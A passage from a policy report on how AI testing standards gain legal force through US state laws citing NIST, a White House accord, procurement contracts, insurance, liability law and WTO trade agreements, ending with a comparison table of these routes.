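| Illinois SB 315 | The same, and audits must follow accepted auditing standards | Compulsory annual auditor | Nobody, though the act sets conditions |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must follow recognised industry standards | Registered auditor | State agency registers but does not endorse |
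| California SB 813 | Agency considers existing standards when it sets criteria | Optional verification organisation | State agency |

### Laws that name the NIST framework

Some US states refer in their laws to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from 2023 that contains no pass marks. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits building AI systems to encourage self-harm, among other uses. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the framework, or with another recognised framework. In 2025, Montana required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider the NIST framework, or a similar one, in their risk policies. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation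 and followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

The Texas reference covers future editions, so NIST can change what the defence requires by publishing a new one. The effect is modest while the text stays general, since a company can show substantial compliance with broad advice in many ways. If NIST added specific tests, a federal agency would be setting the terms of a defence in Texas courts without Texas legislators voting on the change. State constitutions limit the delegation of legislative power, and some state courts have refused to enforce references to future editions.

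### Promises, purchases and premiums

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as it stands, although Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit.

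Such a promise can still have legal effects. The FTC has long treated companies that break their published privacy policies as deceiving consumers, and it could try the same argument against a signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. The argument is stronger for definite promises than for vague ones. Auditors also need criteria, and if the signatories do not agree on any, different companies may be judged by different tests.

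Public buyers can go further than the accord by writing a test into a contract. If a city buys the booking agent for its staff and requires 300 clean runs, the seller must deliver them or risk losing the contract and paying damages. The buyer chooses the standard and usually consults nobody outside the tender. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement limits this choice by requiring buyers, where appropriate, to base technical specifications for goods and services on international standards. It binds the EU, the United States and the other members that have joined it, but not China.

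Insurers have long written standards. In the 1890s American insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has adopted a similar model for AI agents, combining its own standard with audits and insurance.

The booking agent shows why an insurer might care about the number of test runs. Suppose that an unapproved ticket costs the insurer €300 and the travel company handles 100,000 bookings a month. At the upper bounds on the failure rate calculated earlier, the insurer could lose about €1.5 million a month if the agent has completed 60 clean runs, and about €300,000 if it has completed 300. An insurer that prices for the worst plausible case would want the extra 240 test bookings, which cost little by comparison. Unlike a committee of manufacturers,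 the insurer also loses money if its standard is too lax.

An insurer considers only the losses it has to pay. Applicants whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejects seldom sue, so their losses hardly affect the premium. The harm from a catastrophe could exceed the limit of any policy, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the excess.

The duty of care applies even without a contract or a policy. American courts can already consider industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and that rule does not exclude AI tests. A developer that skipped a test most of its competitors ran would have to explain why. In the EU, a new directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that a product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, the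 court must presume it was defective. A harmonised standard could influence such a case indirectly by helping to show whether the provider met those requirements.

### Goods or services

Governments that want foreign developers to pass their tests must also consider trade law. The TBT Agreement covers goods and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The two agreements treat international standards very differently.

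An oven with a built-in AI model is a good, so the TBT Agreement applies to rules about it. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service from abroad. *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009) supports this view, because the Appellate Body held that China's commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings covered electronic delivery. Models that customers download and run themselves are harder to classify, because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service. The EU notified its proposal for the AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021, which suggests that it regarded the act at least partly as a product rule.

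GATS has no equivalent of the TBT duty to use international standards as a basis for regulation. Its Article VI deals with technical standards for services in two main ways:

- Members were to negotiate rules to ensure that such standards do not create unnecessary barriers. They have never completed general rules. About 70 members have accepted a set of their own, but on this point they promise only to encourage open and transparent processes for writing technical standards.
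- Until general rules exist, a member must not undermine its market-opening commitments through technical standards that are unclear or more burdensome than necessary, if nobody could reasonably have expected them when it made the commitments. A panel must take account of international standards "applied by that Member".

The last phrase makes international standards mainly useful for defence. A government that applies one can cite it in its favour, but ignoring one is not a breach. Suppose that ISO and the IEC published a standard requiring agents that make purchases to complete 60 test runs without a failure, and a country required 300. If the agent were sold inside a device, an exporter's government could cite the standard, and the country might have to defend its stricter figure. If customers used the same agent online, the exporter's government would have to show that the rule was unnecessarily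 burdensome, that nobody could have expected it, and that the country had made a commitment covering that service. Most members wrote their commitments in the 1990s, before such agents existed.

GATS, like the TBT Agreement, defines an international body as one whose membership is open to all WTO members. Among the groups that write rules for AI evaluation, SC 42 is the obvious candidate, through its parent organisations. National safety institutes are not open to other countries, METR has no membership, and the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop advanced models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closer because its members are governments and the EU. But to qualify under the dolphin-safe ruling, it would have to admit any WTO member that wants to join. A group that discusses how to test models for weapons-related abilities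 has good reasons to restrict its membership.

A private evaluator or a group of governments can submit its text to a recognised international standards body. The joint ISO and IEC committee that oversees SC 42, their AI subcommittee, lets approved organisations submit finished specifications for a vote by national standards bodies. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines became an international standard that way in 2012. The submitting organisation would write nearly all of the text, and the national bodies would have little time to examine it. If they approved it, every WTO member would have to take it into account when regulating goods.

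### The routes compared

| Route | Who writes the text | Who approves it | Who can object | What follows from non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard under the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC committees | National bodies by vote, then the Commission | Member states and the European Parliament, formally | The provider loses the presumption of conformity |
| EU code of practice | 13 experts whom the Commission appointed | The Commission and the AI Board | Participants could comment on drafts | Closer scrutiny, and a fine if the provider breaches the act |
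| Framework laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer, using standards it chooses | Nobody | Nobody, formally | A civil penalty for breaking its own framework |
| Illinois audit | Auditing bodies, with no settled text for AI | Nobody | Nobody, formally | A civil penalty for failing to have an audit |
| California auditor registry | Industry and public bodies such as ISO and NIST | Nobody, beyond wide recognition | Anyone can report an auditor | The auditor can lose its registration |
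| California verification organisations | The organisations, under criteria from a state agency | The agency designates them | Members of working groups can comment | None, but an audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Texas law naming NIST | NIST | The legislature, which accepted future editions in advance | Anyone, when NIST invites comments | The company may lose a defence |
| White House accord | The White House and the companies | The signatories | Nobody | No direct legal penalty |
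| Public contract | Any body the buyer chooses | The buyer | Bidders, under procurement rules | Loss of the contract, or damages |
| Insurance | The insurer or a body it chooses | The insurer | Customers can go elsewhere | A higher premium, or no cover |
| Duty of care | Any body whose text a party cites | Nobody in advance | The opposing party, in court | Possible damages |
| TBT Agreement | An international body | Its members | A government that finds the standard ineffective or inappropriate | A WTO complaint against the government |
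| GATS | An international body | Its members | Governments need not apply it | None for ignoring the standard |
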